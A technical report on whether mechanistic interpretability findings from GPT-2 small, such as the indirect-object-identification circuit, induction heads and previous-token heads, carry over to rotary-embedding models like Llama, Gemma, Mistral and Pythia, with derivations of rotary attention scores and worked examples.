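# How circuit findings from GPT-2 held up in Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Pythia

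## What was found in GPT-2 and how later models are built differently

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its parts compute. Its best-known results in language models are circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a given task. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers traced several circuits, mostly in GPT-2 small and in toy models of one or two layers. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, became the usual test subject because it has only 12 layers, its weights are public and it runs on a laptop.

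Later open models are also transformers, but their designers replaced many of the parts used in GPT-2. This report covers Pythia (EleutherAI), Llama (Meta), Mistral 7B (Mistral AI) and Gemma (Google). A circuit describes what particular parts of a model do, so a circuit found in GPT-2 may not hold in models with different parts. Llama may have a head that closely matches one that copies names in GPT-2, or it may complete the same sentences in a different way.

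### One sentence inside GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as an English speaker would.

A tokenizer cuts the text into pieces called tokens. Here each word is one token and so is the comma, which makes fourteen. An embedding matrix turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers, and GPT-2 adds a second vector for the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each position that every layer adds its output to and later layers read. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. At the end, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the last position, "to", into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into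 probabilities.

An attention layer consists of several heads that run side by side, each adding its own output to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, showed that a head splits into two halves that one can study separately. Call the current position i and any position up to it j, with residual-stream vectors xᵢ and xⱼ. Multiplying the query and key weights together gives a matrix QK, which scores the pair:

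score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · QK · xⱼ

After division by a constant, a softmax turns the scores for all j into attention weights Aᵢⱼ that sum to one. Multiplying the value and output weights gives a matrix OV, which determines what the head writes at position i:

outᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · OV · xⱼ

The QK circuit determines where an attention head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it moves from there. If the attention weights are held at their recorded values, the head's output is a linear function of its input, which is why so much early work could analyze heads by multiplying matrices and examining the result.

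In the example, a few late heads in GPT-2 small attend mainly to "Mary" from the position of "to". Their OV matrices copy the attended token, so these heads raise the logit of "Mary". Researchers label heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

Nothing about the word "to" favours Mary over John, however. The copying heads depend on information that earlier heads have put into the residual stream, and Elhage and colleagues call this dependence composition. It comes in three forms, according to which input of the later head reads the earlier head's output. The example contains all of them, as Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out:

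- K-composition (keys): an early head writes onto "and" the information that "John" came just before it. At the second "John", a later head's query matches that key, so the head attends to "and".
- V-composition (values): the later head leaves a signal at the second "John" that this name is a repeat. Another head, working from "to", attends to the second "John" and carries the signal forward.
- Q-composition (queries): the signal now sits at "to", where it enters the queries of the copying heads and steers their attention away from John.

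Researchers usually measure the outcome as a logit difference, the model's score for the right answer minus its score for a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Wang and colleagues found an average difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, because many words that are not names can also come next. The logit difference compares only the two names.

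Researchers test how much a component matters by ablating it, which means replacing its output with zero or an average and measuring how far performance falls. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy, perhaps because later layers use a component's typical output much like a constant. They instead used averages over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appears twice and keeps the rest. Ablation can still understate a component's role. When they ablated all three of the main copying heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5% because other heads took over.

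Activation patching takes the replacement value from a different prompt. For example, researchers can run the model on "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", save the output of one head, and insert it into the run on the original sentence. If the logit difference collapses, that head carried information about the names. Path patching does the same along a single route. It swaps the output of the chosen head, holds all other attention heads at their original values, lets the MLPs recompute, and records the resulting input to the component of interest. A final run replaces only that component's input with the recorded value. This distinguishes heads that affect the answer directly from heads that act through other heads.

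### The findings, 2021 to 2023

In December 2021 Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in toy transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. When a token repeats, an induction head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence and predicts it again. In these models, induction heads depended, through K-composition, on a previous-token head in the layer below, which attends mainly to the token immediately before the current one. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads appeared in a narrow window early on, during which the models also became much better at using long contexts.

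The running example is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues published in November 2022. It has 26 attention heads in seven classes. When they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages, the model kept 87% of its logit difference. They also took a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up with the same design. Only a few heads acted directly on the logits there too, but not all of them attended to the two names, so it was uncertain how far the circuit carried over even within one model family.

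Two of the heads in GPT-2 small, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to the right answer, "Mary", and lower its score. Wang and colleagues speculated that this hedges the model's predictions. In 2023, researchers described head 10.7 more generally as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token that is already predicted and has appeared earlier in the text.

Successor heads, also first described in 2023, map an item in an ordered series to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday. Researchers reported them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 from the outset, so the evidence for them never came from GPT-2 alone.

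### What the later designs change

The change in position encoding affects attention most directly. GPT-2 adds learned absolute position embeddings to the input, so every later layer can read a token's position from the residual stream. The later models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys inside each attention layer so that the score depends on the distance between two tokens. Their input to the residual stream therefore contains no position information. The toy models in which Elhage and colleagues found induction heads also added position information only at the queries and keys, so in this respect they are closer to Llama than to GPT-2.

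The MLP also changed between GPT-2 and Llama 2. In GPT-2 it computes GELU(xW₁)W₂, where GELU is a smooth activation function and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Llama 2 has a gated MLP with three matrices, which *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) writes as (Swish(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃)W₂. Each neuron's value is now the product of an activated projection and a linear one. This design is called SwiGLU, or GeGLU if it uses GELU instead of Swish. The first Llama report, *LLaMA* (2023), uses two thirds of the usual number of neurons, which keeps the number of weights the same. The change may matter for the GPT-2 circuits even though they consist of attention heads. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did IOI well with any single MLP after the first removed, but failed when they removed all of them.

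Grouped-query attention lets several query heads share one set of keys and values, whereas GPT-2 gives each head its own. According to the report *Llama 2* (2023), Meta used it only in the 34B and 70B models, to make them more efficient to run.

Normalization, the rescaling of the stream before each layer reads it, seems to be the mildest of the changes. GPT-2's LayerNorm subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies learned weights, while RMSNorm skips the subtraction. Elhage and colleagues had already shown how to fold everything except the division into the neighbouring matrices, and *Spectral Filters* does the same with the learned rescaling in Llama 2. Gemma 2 is more complicated because it also normalizes the output of each attention layer and MLP, so a head's output is rescaled again before it joins the stream.

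GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to compute the final scores for the next token. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained the Pythia models with two separate matrices, citing earlier work suggesting that this makes interpretability research easier.

The order of work inside a layer differs as well. In GPT-2 the MLP comes after attention and reads its output, as one can see in the code that thomwolf (2019), in *GPT-2 TensorFlow block class*, posted. Pythia runs the two in parallel from the same input, a design that Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, had adopted for speed:

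x + Attn(LN₁(x)) + FF(LN₂(x))

Here LN₁ and LN₂ are two layer norms and FF is the MLP. An MLP in Pythia cannot use the output of attention in the same layer, which affects a common shortcut for reading a head's weights. Researchers often replace the raw embedding with the effective embedding, which is a token's representation after the first MLP layer. In GPT-2 the input to that MLP includes the output of the first attention layer, whereas in Pythia it is only the token's embedding.

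The last difference is the tokenizer. GPT-2 uses byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary by merging frequent character sequences. Black and colleagues trained a new BPE tokenizer with the same vocabulary size, 50,257 tokens, on the Pile, a large public text collection, and Pythia reuses it. Llama 2's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and splits every number into single digits. Wang and colleagues chose only names, places and objects that were one token long in GPT-2, so that token positions would line up across sentences. Anyone who reruns their experiment on a model with a different tokenizer has to check that each word is still one token long.

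The table compares the designs. The entries for Llama 3, Mistral 7B and the two Gemma generations are common knowledge, and readers can confirm them in the configuration files and model code released with the weights.

| Model | Position encoding | MLP type | Key-value sharing | Normalization | Embeddings | Blocks | Tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned absolute | Ordinary, GELU | None | LayerNorm | Tied | Sequential | BPE, 50,257 tokens |
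| Pythia | RoPE on 25% of dimensions | Ordinary, GELU | None | LayerNorm | Untied | Parallel | BPE trained on the Pile, 50,257 tokens |
| Llama 2 | RoPE | Gated, SwiGLU | None in 7B and 13B; grouped in 34B and 70B | RMSNorm | Untied | Sequential | SentencePiece BPE, 32,000 tokens |
| Llama 3 | RoPE | Gated, SwiGLU | Grouped | RMSNorm | Untied in 8B and 70B; tied in the 1B and 3B models of Llama 3.2 | Sequential | BPE, about 128,000 tokens |
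| Mistral 7B | RoPE | Gated, SwiGLU | Grouped | RMSNorm | Untied | Sequential | SentencePiece BPE, 32,000 tokens |
| Gemma 1 | RoPE | Gated, GeGLU | One set for all heads in 2B; none in 7B | RMSNorm | Tied | Sequential | SentencePiece, about 256,000 tokens |
| Gemma 2 | RoPE | Gated, GeGLU | Grouped | RMSNorm before and after each sublayer | Tied | Sequential | SentencePiece, about 256,000 tokens |

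Later models combine these changes differently. Pythia has RoPE and untied embeddings but keeps ordinary MLPs and unshared attention, while Gemma has gated MLPs but tied embeddings. Short of training new models, these mixtures are the only controls available. If a finding holds in Pythia but fails in Llama 2 7B, RoPE and untied embeddings are not enough to explain the failure, and the likely causes are the gated MLP, the normalization, the block order or the tokenizer. If a finding fails in every untied model but holds in Gemma, the embeddings are the likely reason.

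These models make poor experiments because each differs from GPT-2 small in more than one column of the table. The closest is the 160M-parameter Pythia, which has the same number of layers and heads and the same vector size, but differs in four columns and in training data. All the later models use some form of RoPE. Gated MLPs and RMSNorm appear together in every model that has either, so comparing these models cannot separate their effects. Chance also plays a part, because two training runs of one design from different random starting points can produce different heads. Biderman and colleagues considered releasing repeated runs of each Pythia model but decided against it, estimating that 25 random starts would cost about 10 million dollars. Pythia does allow a clean comparison by size. Its eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, share one design and were trained on the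 same data in the same order, with 154 saved checkpoints each.

### Three levels of replication

The claim that a GPT-2 circuit also exists in Llama can mean several things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence for a weak version of the claim as evidence for a strong one.

In the weakest sense, a finding holds up if some head in the new model behaves in the way that defines the type. Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by feeding a model a sequence of random tokens and then repeating it. A head counts as an induction head if, at a repeated token, it attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's score. They chose a test that doesn't require knowing how the head does this because analysing the weights is much harder in large models with MLPs.

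A stronger claim is that the models run the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps in the same order. Evidence for this comes from intervening on the connections between heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the keys of the induction heads back to two previous-token heads, 2.2 and 4.11. Behaviour alone can't establish that the algorithm is the same, because Elhage and colleagues point out that models with position embeddings in the residual stream can also build an induction head by arithmetic on positions. Two heads could therefore score identically on random tokens while running different algorithms.

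The strongest claim is that the weights implement the algorithm in the same way, and testing it requires reading the matrices. In their toy model, Elhage and colleagues checked whether the QK matrix, taken through the previous-token head, matches a token to itself, and whether the OV matrix copies. They summarized the matrices by their eigenvalues, since a matrix that maps tokens to themselves tends to have positive ones, and the induction heads stood out on both measures. Weight-level work is also easy to get wrong. A software bug had distorted their diagram of which heads compose with which, and the corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

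Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning the improvement in prediction as the context gets longer, but their evidence was weaker for larger models. They rated it strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLPs, and medium and correlational for large models.

Not all of the original GPT-2 findings reach the strongest level of evidence either. Wang and colleagues say they skipped the parameter-level check on the induction heads in the IOI circuit for lack of time. They also found that these heads signal the position of the repeated name, whereas induction heads in toy models predicted the next token, and they did not work out how the heads do this. For that part of the circuit, researchers studying Llama or Gemma can compare their results with GPT-2's algorithm but not with a weight-level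 account.

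## Previous-token heads with rotary position embeddings

GPT-2 small, Gemma, Llama and other models with RoPE all have previous-token heads. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads depend on them. Previous-token heads behave much the same way in all of these models, but the algorithm differs.

### How GPT-2 small finds the previous token

GPT-2 has 1,024 learned position vectors, one for each position it can process. Plotted along the three directions in which they vary most, the vectors form a helix with neighbouring positions next to each other. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, found a similar shape deeper in the model. They ran 6,400 text sequences through GPT-2, averaged the residual stream at each position across sequences and subtracted the overall mean. In nearly all layers, the averages formed a spiral spanning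 only about 11 dimensions. The spiral was large, measuring 0.84 relative to the whole centred residual stream on a scale from 0 to 1.

A head could use the helix directly. Moving back one position along the helix is nearly the same rotation everywhere, so a single QK matrix could map the vector for position i to the vector for position i − 1 and match it against the keys. But neighbouring points lie close together, so positions i and i − 2 would score almost as high as i − 1. Other information in the residual stream also has components in the position directions, and these could easily outweigh such a small difference.

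GPT-2 small seems to work differently. Averaging the position vectors in groups of ten, so that ten neighbouring tokens receive identical vectors, barely changes the behaviour of the main previous-token heads (2.2, 3.3 and 4.11) or the model's output. The heads must therefore get the exact order of nearby tokens from the only other source available, the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all earlier tokens. Their output differs from position to position because each token has one more predecessor than the token before it. By layer 2 the residual stream contains a new helix, distinct from the one at the input.

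Head 2.2 reads this new helix and gives higher scores to later tokens in the neighbourhood, rather than favouring a fixed point on the helix. The mask removes everything after the current token, which would leave the current token with the highest score. However, the head also lowers the score of any token that resembles the current one, and the current token resembles itself most. The previous token therefore has the highest remaining score.

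The result is rough. Head 3.3, which works the same way, gives the previous token only about twice as much attention as all other tokens together. For head 4.11 the ratio is about a hundred. Its raw scores peak one step back, and it appears to achieve this by combining the outputs of the earlier, rougher heads. Averaging the position information in the residual stream in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damages the attention pattern of head 2.2, while doing the same just before layer 4 hardly affects head 4.11. The method also fails when the same word occurs twice in a row, because the penalty for resembling the current token then falls on the previous token too.

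The evidence for this account is informal, mostly attention patterns on individual prompts and a few interventions, so details may change under a larger test. The weights do fit the account. Song and Zhong found that in many GPT-2 heads the QK matrix splits into a small part that acts on the position directions and a diagonal part that raises or lowers the score between similar tokens. Head 2.2 would need exactly these two parts, with a negative diagonal.

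### The rotary score

With RoPE, each head computes its query and key as usual, splits each of them into pairs of numbers and treats every pair as a point in a plane. It then rotates the points. At position i, a pair with frequency θ turns through the angle iθ. Writing R(α) for a rotation by α, the score for one pair is

(R(iθ) qᵢ)ᵀ (R(jθ) kⱼ) = qᵢᵀ R(iθ)ᵀ R(jθ) kⱼ = qᵢᵀ R((j − i)θ) kⱼ

The last step holds because transposing a rotation reverses it and two rotations in a row add their angles. The positions i and j survive only as a difference. Let Δ = i − j be the distance back from the current token, and let φ be the angle from key to query before any rotation. A dot product in a plane is the product of the two lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so summing over all pairs ℓ gives

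score(i, j) = Σ_ℓ |qᵢ,ℓ| |kⱼ,ℓ| cos(θ_ℓ Δ + φ_ℓ)

The frequencies are fixed before training. The usual choice is θ_ℓ = 10000^(−2ℓ/d), where d is the number of dimensions in the head's query and ℓ numbers the pairs from zero. A head in Llama 2 7B has 128 dimensions and so 64 pairs. The fastest pair turns by one radian per token and completes a full rotation in about six tokens, while the slowest takes more than 50,000.

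RoPE does not modify the value vectors, so it adds no information about the source position to a head's output. Some position information still reaches the residual stream. When Song and Zhong applied their averaging to Llama 2, the position averages had a relative size between 0.07 and 0.21 depending on the text, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2. The causal mask is a likely cause, since it makes early and late positions differ even in a model with no position encoding.

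### Queries and keys that barely depend on the token

The rotary score depends on distance, but also on the lengths and the angle φ, which vary with the tokens. For a head to always attend to the previous token, the lengths and φ must be nearly the same for every token.

Wendler (2025), in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*, built a previous-token head by hand. He assumed that one coordinate of the residual stream has the same value at every position. The key matrix reads only that coordinate and produces the vector (1, 0, 1, 0, …) for every token. The query matrix produces the same vector, rotated by one position and multiplied by a constant α. The score for a key Δ positions before the query is then α times the sum of cos(θ_ℓ(Δ − 1)), which is largest at Δ = 1. With α = 100, the attention pattern looked like that of real previous-token heads. Wendler suggested that searching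 for query and key matrices of rank one, which map every input to a multiple of a single vector, might reveal purely positional heads in trained models.

Trained models do something close to this, though a search of that kind would miss it. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that also uses RoPE, for heads that attend at a fixed distance back. Such heads show up as a diagonal line in a plot of the attention weights. For each head and distance, they averaged the attention over 500 long documents, cut to 6,000 tokens each, leaving out the first four positions, which attract unusually high attention. A head qualified if its average was at least 0.1. At a distance of one token, they list 39 heads in Gemma-7B and 50 in Llama3. The threshold is loose, and many of these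 heads also attend elsewhere.

They then repeated the measurement on 500 prompts of tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The previous-token pattern became stronger in most heads, which suggests that these heads don't choose the previous token based on its content.

To see why, Cheng and colleagues put the queries of all tokens in a prompt, before rotation, into one matrix and the keys, also before rotation, into another. If all queries point in one direction, their matrix has rank one. The measure r₁ is the largest squared singular value of a matrix divided by the sum of all its squared singular values, so a value of 1 means the matrix has rank one. The table gives the three strongest previous-token heads in each model.

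| Head | Attention to previous token, documents | Attention to previous token, random tokens | r₁ of queries | r₁ of keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B 0.7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.888 | 0.942 |
| Gemma-7B 19.13 | 0.364 | 0.741 | 0.895 | 0.896 |
| Gemma-7B 13.3 | 0.333 | 0.752 | 0.885 | 0.914 |
| Llama3-8B 0.2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.957 | 0.860 |
| Llama3-8B 14.26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.965 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-8B 1.20 | 0.333 | 0.749 | 0.978 | 0.838 |
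| Qwen2.5-7B 21.15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.712 |
| Qwen2.5-7B 13.13 | 0.664 | 0.904 | 0.952 | 0.699 |
| Qwen2.5-7B 0.6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.912 | 0.999 |

The residual-stream vectors that these heads read are far more varied than their queries and keys. Capturing 95% of the squared singular values takes 180 dimensions for the input to Gemma's head 0.7, but only two for its queries and two for its keys. The weight matrices are not low-rank either, needing 122 dimensions for the query matrix and 135 for the key matrix to reach the same 95%. The queries and keys are uniform because of how the inputs and weights combine. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama3, token embeddings lie roughly on a cone, so each has a large component along one shared axis, and the weights of these heads amplify that axis. In Qwen2.5, the cause is a large constant vector that the model adds to every query and key.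 Both mechanisms play the same role as Wendler's constant coordinate. The effect is strong in Gemma and more moderate in Llama3, and Cheng and colleagues analysed the cause only in the first layer.

With nearly constant queries and keys, the lengths and angles in the rotary score become constants too, and the score depends only on distance:

score(Δ) ≈ Σ_ℓ A_ℓ cos(θ_ℓ Δ + φ_ℓ)

This is an approximation, and the table shows where it is weakest. Cheng and colleagues claim only that at least one of the two matrices is close to rank one. In Qwen2.5's head 21.15, the queries are nearly uniform but the keys are not, so the score must still depend somewhat on which token is at position j. The random-token test is better evidence than the rank measurements because it varies the content as much as possible and the head still attends one step back. Ordinary text probably lowers the scores because its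 tokens give the heads something else to attend to.

Head 0.7 is also the clearest contrast with GPT-2. It is in Gemma's first layer, so it can't depend on earlier heads, and it gives the previous token 90% of its attention. GPT-2 small has no comparably sharp head until layer 4. A later head like 21.15 could in principle still use the output of earlier heads, and nobody has ruled this out by intervention. The rotary version should at least avoid GPT-2's difficulty with doubled words, since it doesn't penalize tokens for resembling the current one.

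Cheng and colleagues also proved that training can produce such heads. They analysed a simplified two-layer attention-only model that learns to continue a list of input–output pairs. If the embeddings lie on a cone and the frequencies satisfy a condition they checked in the three real models, gradient descent makes the first layer attend to the previous token, with an error that shrinks as the prompt grows. The proof shows that these conditions are sufficient in a small model with most of its weights fixed in advance, but it doesn't rule out other ways such heads could form in a large model.

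### A worked example

Take a head with three frequencies, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 radians per token, all with amplitude 1. To make each cosine peak at distance one, set its phase to minus its frequency. The score at distance Δ is then

score(Δ) = cos(Δ − 1) + cos(0.5(Δ − 1)) + cos(0.1(Δ − 1))

| Distance | cos(Δ − 1) | cos(0.5(Δ − 1)) | cos(0.1(Δ − 1)) | Score | Attention weight | Weight with amplitude 10 |
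|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current token) | 0.540 | 0.878 | 0.995 | 2.413 | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| 1 (previous token) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 3.000 | 44.2% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 0.540 | 0.878 | 0.995 | 2.413 | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| 3 | −0.416 | 0.540 | 0.980 | 1.104 | 6.6% | 0.0% |

The attention weights come from a softmax over these four positions. At amplitude 1, the previous token gets the largest weight, but only by a small margin. Larger queries and keys raise the amplitude, and at 10 the head attends almost entirely to the previous token.

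The head's attention to the previous token depends mostly on the pair of dimensions that rotates fastest. If the head stops rotating that pair, so that it contributes the same amount at every distance, the previous token's weight falls from 99.4% to 64% at amplitude 10. If the head stops rotating the slowest pair instead, the weight changes by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Cheng and colleagues ran this kind of test on the real models. In Qwen2.5, for example, they divided the 64 frequencies into high, medium and low bands, disabled one band at a time by leaving six of its pairs unrotated, and measured the attention again. In Gemma's head 0.7, attention to the previous token dropped from 0.904 to 0.043 when they disabled high frequencies and stayed at 0.902 when they disabled either of the other bands. In Llama3's head 0.2, it fell from 0.560 to 0.114 with high frequencies disabled,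 0.530 with medium and 0.557 with low. Qwen2.5's head 21.15 behaved the same way. In Gemma's heads 19.13 and 13.3, however, the score fell by the same amount whichever band they disabled, so the test doesn't show which band matters for them.

### What the slow frequencies do

Cosines repeat, which the four-token example is too short to show. The pairs with frequencies 1 and 0.5 nearly realign about 13 tokens further back. Without the slowest pair, a token 14 steps back would receive about 31% as much weight as the previous token, even at amplitude 10. The slowest pair suppresses that repeat, but it nearly completes a full turn itself after 63 tokens. At distance 64, all three cosines are close to 1 again, and that token gets 84% of the previous token's weight. The head needs an even slower pair to keep its attention on nearby tokens.

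Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found pairs that play this part. He studied mainly Phi-1, a small code model from Microsoft with a context of 2,048 tokens. Certain slow pairs had exceptionally large queries and keys across many heads and layers, and he called them rotary offset features. He defined them by the requirement that, at every distance within the context, the pair's contribution stays below its value at distance zero. Two bounds follow, where p is the context length and φ is, as before, the angle from key to query (Jonasson measures it from query to key, which reverses the second bound):

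θ < 2π / p  and  0 < φ < π − pθ/2

The frequency bound keeps the pair from completing a full turn within the context. The angle bound makes the pair's contribution fall from the start and keeps it from returning to its initial value before the context ends.

In a head that attends to the nearest few tokens, the pair Jonasson examined contributes about −35 to the attention score at distance zero and rotates less than half a circle over the whole context. It has little effect over the first 50 or so tokens, because it shifts all their scores by about the same amount and a constant shift doesn't change the softmax output. Further back, it lowers scores that would otherwise rise when the faster pairs come back into phase. In Phi-1, the large values begin with the first pair slow enough to satisfy the frequency bound. Jonasson also found offset features in Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, though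 these models differ a good deal in design.

Phi-1 also has the fast component that the worked example requires. Where the fastest-rotating pair of dimensions is large, its query and key tend to be about one radian apart. That pair also rotates by one radian per token, so its contribution to the attention score peaks at a distance of one token.

This is probably compatible with the finding that low frequencies hardly matter to heads that attend a fixed distance back, although the two results seem to conflict. Cheng and colleagues disabled only six pairs at a time, and the remaining slow pairs may have been enough to keep attention to distant tokens low. Their bands are also relative to each model's own frequencies, so "low" in Qwen2.5 and "slow" in Phi-1 may not mean the same number of tokens per rotation.

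Cheng and colleagues found heads in Llama3 and Qwen2.5 whose attention peaks at fixed distances of more than 500 tokens, such as 937 tokens back in Qwen2.5's head 0.7. The attention at any one such distance averages only about 0.001, but that is roughly five times what an even spread would give.

### Heads for position and heads for content

With rotary embeddings, heads that look for particular tokens and heads that look at particular distances seem to use different frequencies. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, found that some heads in Gemma-7B rely mostly on the very highest frequencies. These heads had purely positional patterns, attending either to the current token or to the previous one. The link was consistent enough that positional heads could be found by looking for high-frequency use. The paper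 also proves that a single rotary head can learn both patterns, which a single head without any position encoding cannot. Barbero and colleagues suspected that low frequencies carry meaning, because a pair of dimensions that barely rotates lets a query match a key by content at almost any distance.

Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025) defined this distinction precisely in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*. When the tokens before a fixed query are shuffled, a head acts positionally if the score at each position stays the same regardless of which token is there, and symbolically if each token keeps its score wherever it moves. They proved that a head can do both only if its scores are all equal, in which case it spreads its attention evenly.

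Any rotary head whose keys are all identical acts positionally under this definition. Gemma's head 0.7 comes close to that condition because its keys are nearly rank-one. The uniform queries of Qwen2.5's head 21.15 don't make it positional in the same way, because the definition already holds the query fixed.

For real models, they gave each head a positional score and a symbolic score. They built prompts from 256 statements of the form "Alice likes the color Red", with a question about one person at the end. They then swapped blocks of the prompt and measured whether attention stayed in place (positional) or moved with the text (symbolic). Across Gemma 2, Qwen2 and Llama 3, symbolic heads used low frequencies and positional heads used moderately high ones. Heads that used the highest frequencies scored high on both measures, which means they spread their attention nearly evenly.

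That last result looks inconsistent with Gemma-7B, where the highest frequencies belong to sharp previous-token heads. The test may explain the difference, because a previous-token head at the end of the prompt puts nearly all its attention on the last words of the question and would look flat over the blocks of statements. Anyone using these scores to find previous-token heads would do better to also check attention to the previous token.

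Urrutia and colleagues also have causal evidence from a small one-head transformer, which performed a purely positional task well only when they gave it relatively high frequencies, and a purely symbolic task well only with low frequencies. The later paper *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) applies the same scores to a 12-layer rotary model with one head per layer, which removes interactions between heads in the same layer, and then tests its predictions on multi-head models.

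In *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, Bento (2026) measures how much a head could respond to position, whatever text it reads. He splits the QK matrix at distance Δ into the matrix at distance zero and the change that rotation makes to it. The measure, ρ, is the squared size of the change divided by the squared size of the matrix at distance zero, averaged over distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In four rotary models, including Mistral 7B, the heads with the strongest induction behaviour had low ρ, as one would expect of heads that match content. Bento did not test whether high ρ identifies previous-token heads. High ρ may not be enough to identify them, because in Gemma and Llama3 the uniform queries and keys depend on the residual stream as well as on the weights.

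### Pythia's partial rotation

Gemma, Llama and Qwen2.5 rotate every pair, whereas Pythia rotates only a quarter of each query and key. In the 160M model a head has 64 dimensions, so 16 of them rotate, as eight pairs, and 48 do not. Jonasson gives the score for models of this kind, which he applied to Phi-1, where half the dimensions rotate:

score(i, j) = Σ (rotated pairs) |qᵢ,ℓ| |kⱼ,ℓ| cos(θ_ℓ Δ + φ_ℓ) + Σ (unrotated dimensions) qᵢ,ₘ kⱼ,ₘ

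The unrotated part of the attention score can depend on content but not on distance. If a head's queries and keys are nearly constant, this part adds nearly the same number to every score, which has little effect after softmax. A previous-token head in Pythia could therefore work the same way as one in Gemma, with fewer cosines contributing to its scores.

Having fewer cosines makes the attention pattern somewhat less sharp. With the usual formula, Pythia's eight frequencies run from 1 down to about 0.0003, each about a third of the one before. If every pair has amplitude 1 and peaks at distance one, the previous token outscores the current token by about 0.51. Rotating all 64 dimensions would give 32 frequencies over nearly the same range, several of them fast, and raise the margin to about 1.08. To match that margin, a Pythia head would need its rotated queries and keys to be about 1.4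 times as long, and training can easily produce that increase. The fastest frequency, which would do the most damage if lost, is the same in both cases.

Partial rotation could matter more for heads that match content. In a fully rotated model, such a head has to rely on slowly rotating pairs of dimensions, and even these turn a little with distance. In Pythia, it can use the 48 unrotated dimensions and ignore position completely. Frequency use would then be a poorer guide to what a head does, because a content head in Pythia might use no rotary frequency at all. The unrotated part of the QK matrix would also be easier to interpret from the weights, because it is fixed, as in GPT-2, while the rotated part changes with distance.

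## Induction heads in Llama, Gemma and Pythia

Llama, Gemma and Pythia all have induction heads, so that early finding carried over easily. It is less certain which algorithm the heads use, because a transformer can build an induction head in two ways and RoPE removes the information that one of them needs. Researchers also disagree about how much models rely on these heads to learn from examples in the prompt.

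### Two ways to build an induction head

Suppose token A is at position 5, token B follows it at position 6, and A appears again at position 40. An induction head at position 40 should attend to position 6 and raise the logit of B. A and B may have nothing in common, so the head can't find position 6 by comparing the two tokens. It needs a head in an earlier layer to copy information about A to position 6, which is why, as Olsson and colleagues note, one-layer models have no induction heads.

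Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out both known constructions, which differ in what the earlier head supplies. K-composition works as follows:

1. At position 6, a previous-token head attends to position 5 and copies A's identity into the residual stream. The vector at position 6 now contains B and a tag that means "preceded by A".
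2. At position 40, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A. The tag at position 6 is part of that position's key, so the query and key match.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies B to position 40 and raises its logit.

Write e(A) for the embedding of A and OV_prev for the OV matrix of the previous-token head. The tag is OV_prev · e(A), and it adds this to the induction head's score:

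score(40, 6) ≈ e(A)ᵀ · QK · OV_prev · e(A)

The head works for any token if the product QK · OV_prev gives a high score to every token paired with itself and low scores to all other pairs. Elhage and colleagues tested for this property in their toy model.

Q-composition uses positions instead:

1. At position 40, a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, finds A at position 5. It copies the position vector p₅ to position 40.
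2. The induction head computes its query from p₅. Its QK matrix matches each position vector with the next one, so the query matches the key at position 6, which contains p₆.
3. The OV matrix copies B, as before.

The corresponding term in the score is

score(40, 6) ≈ (OV_dup · p₅)ᵀ · QK · p₆

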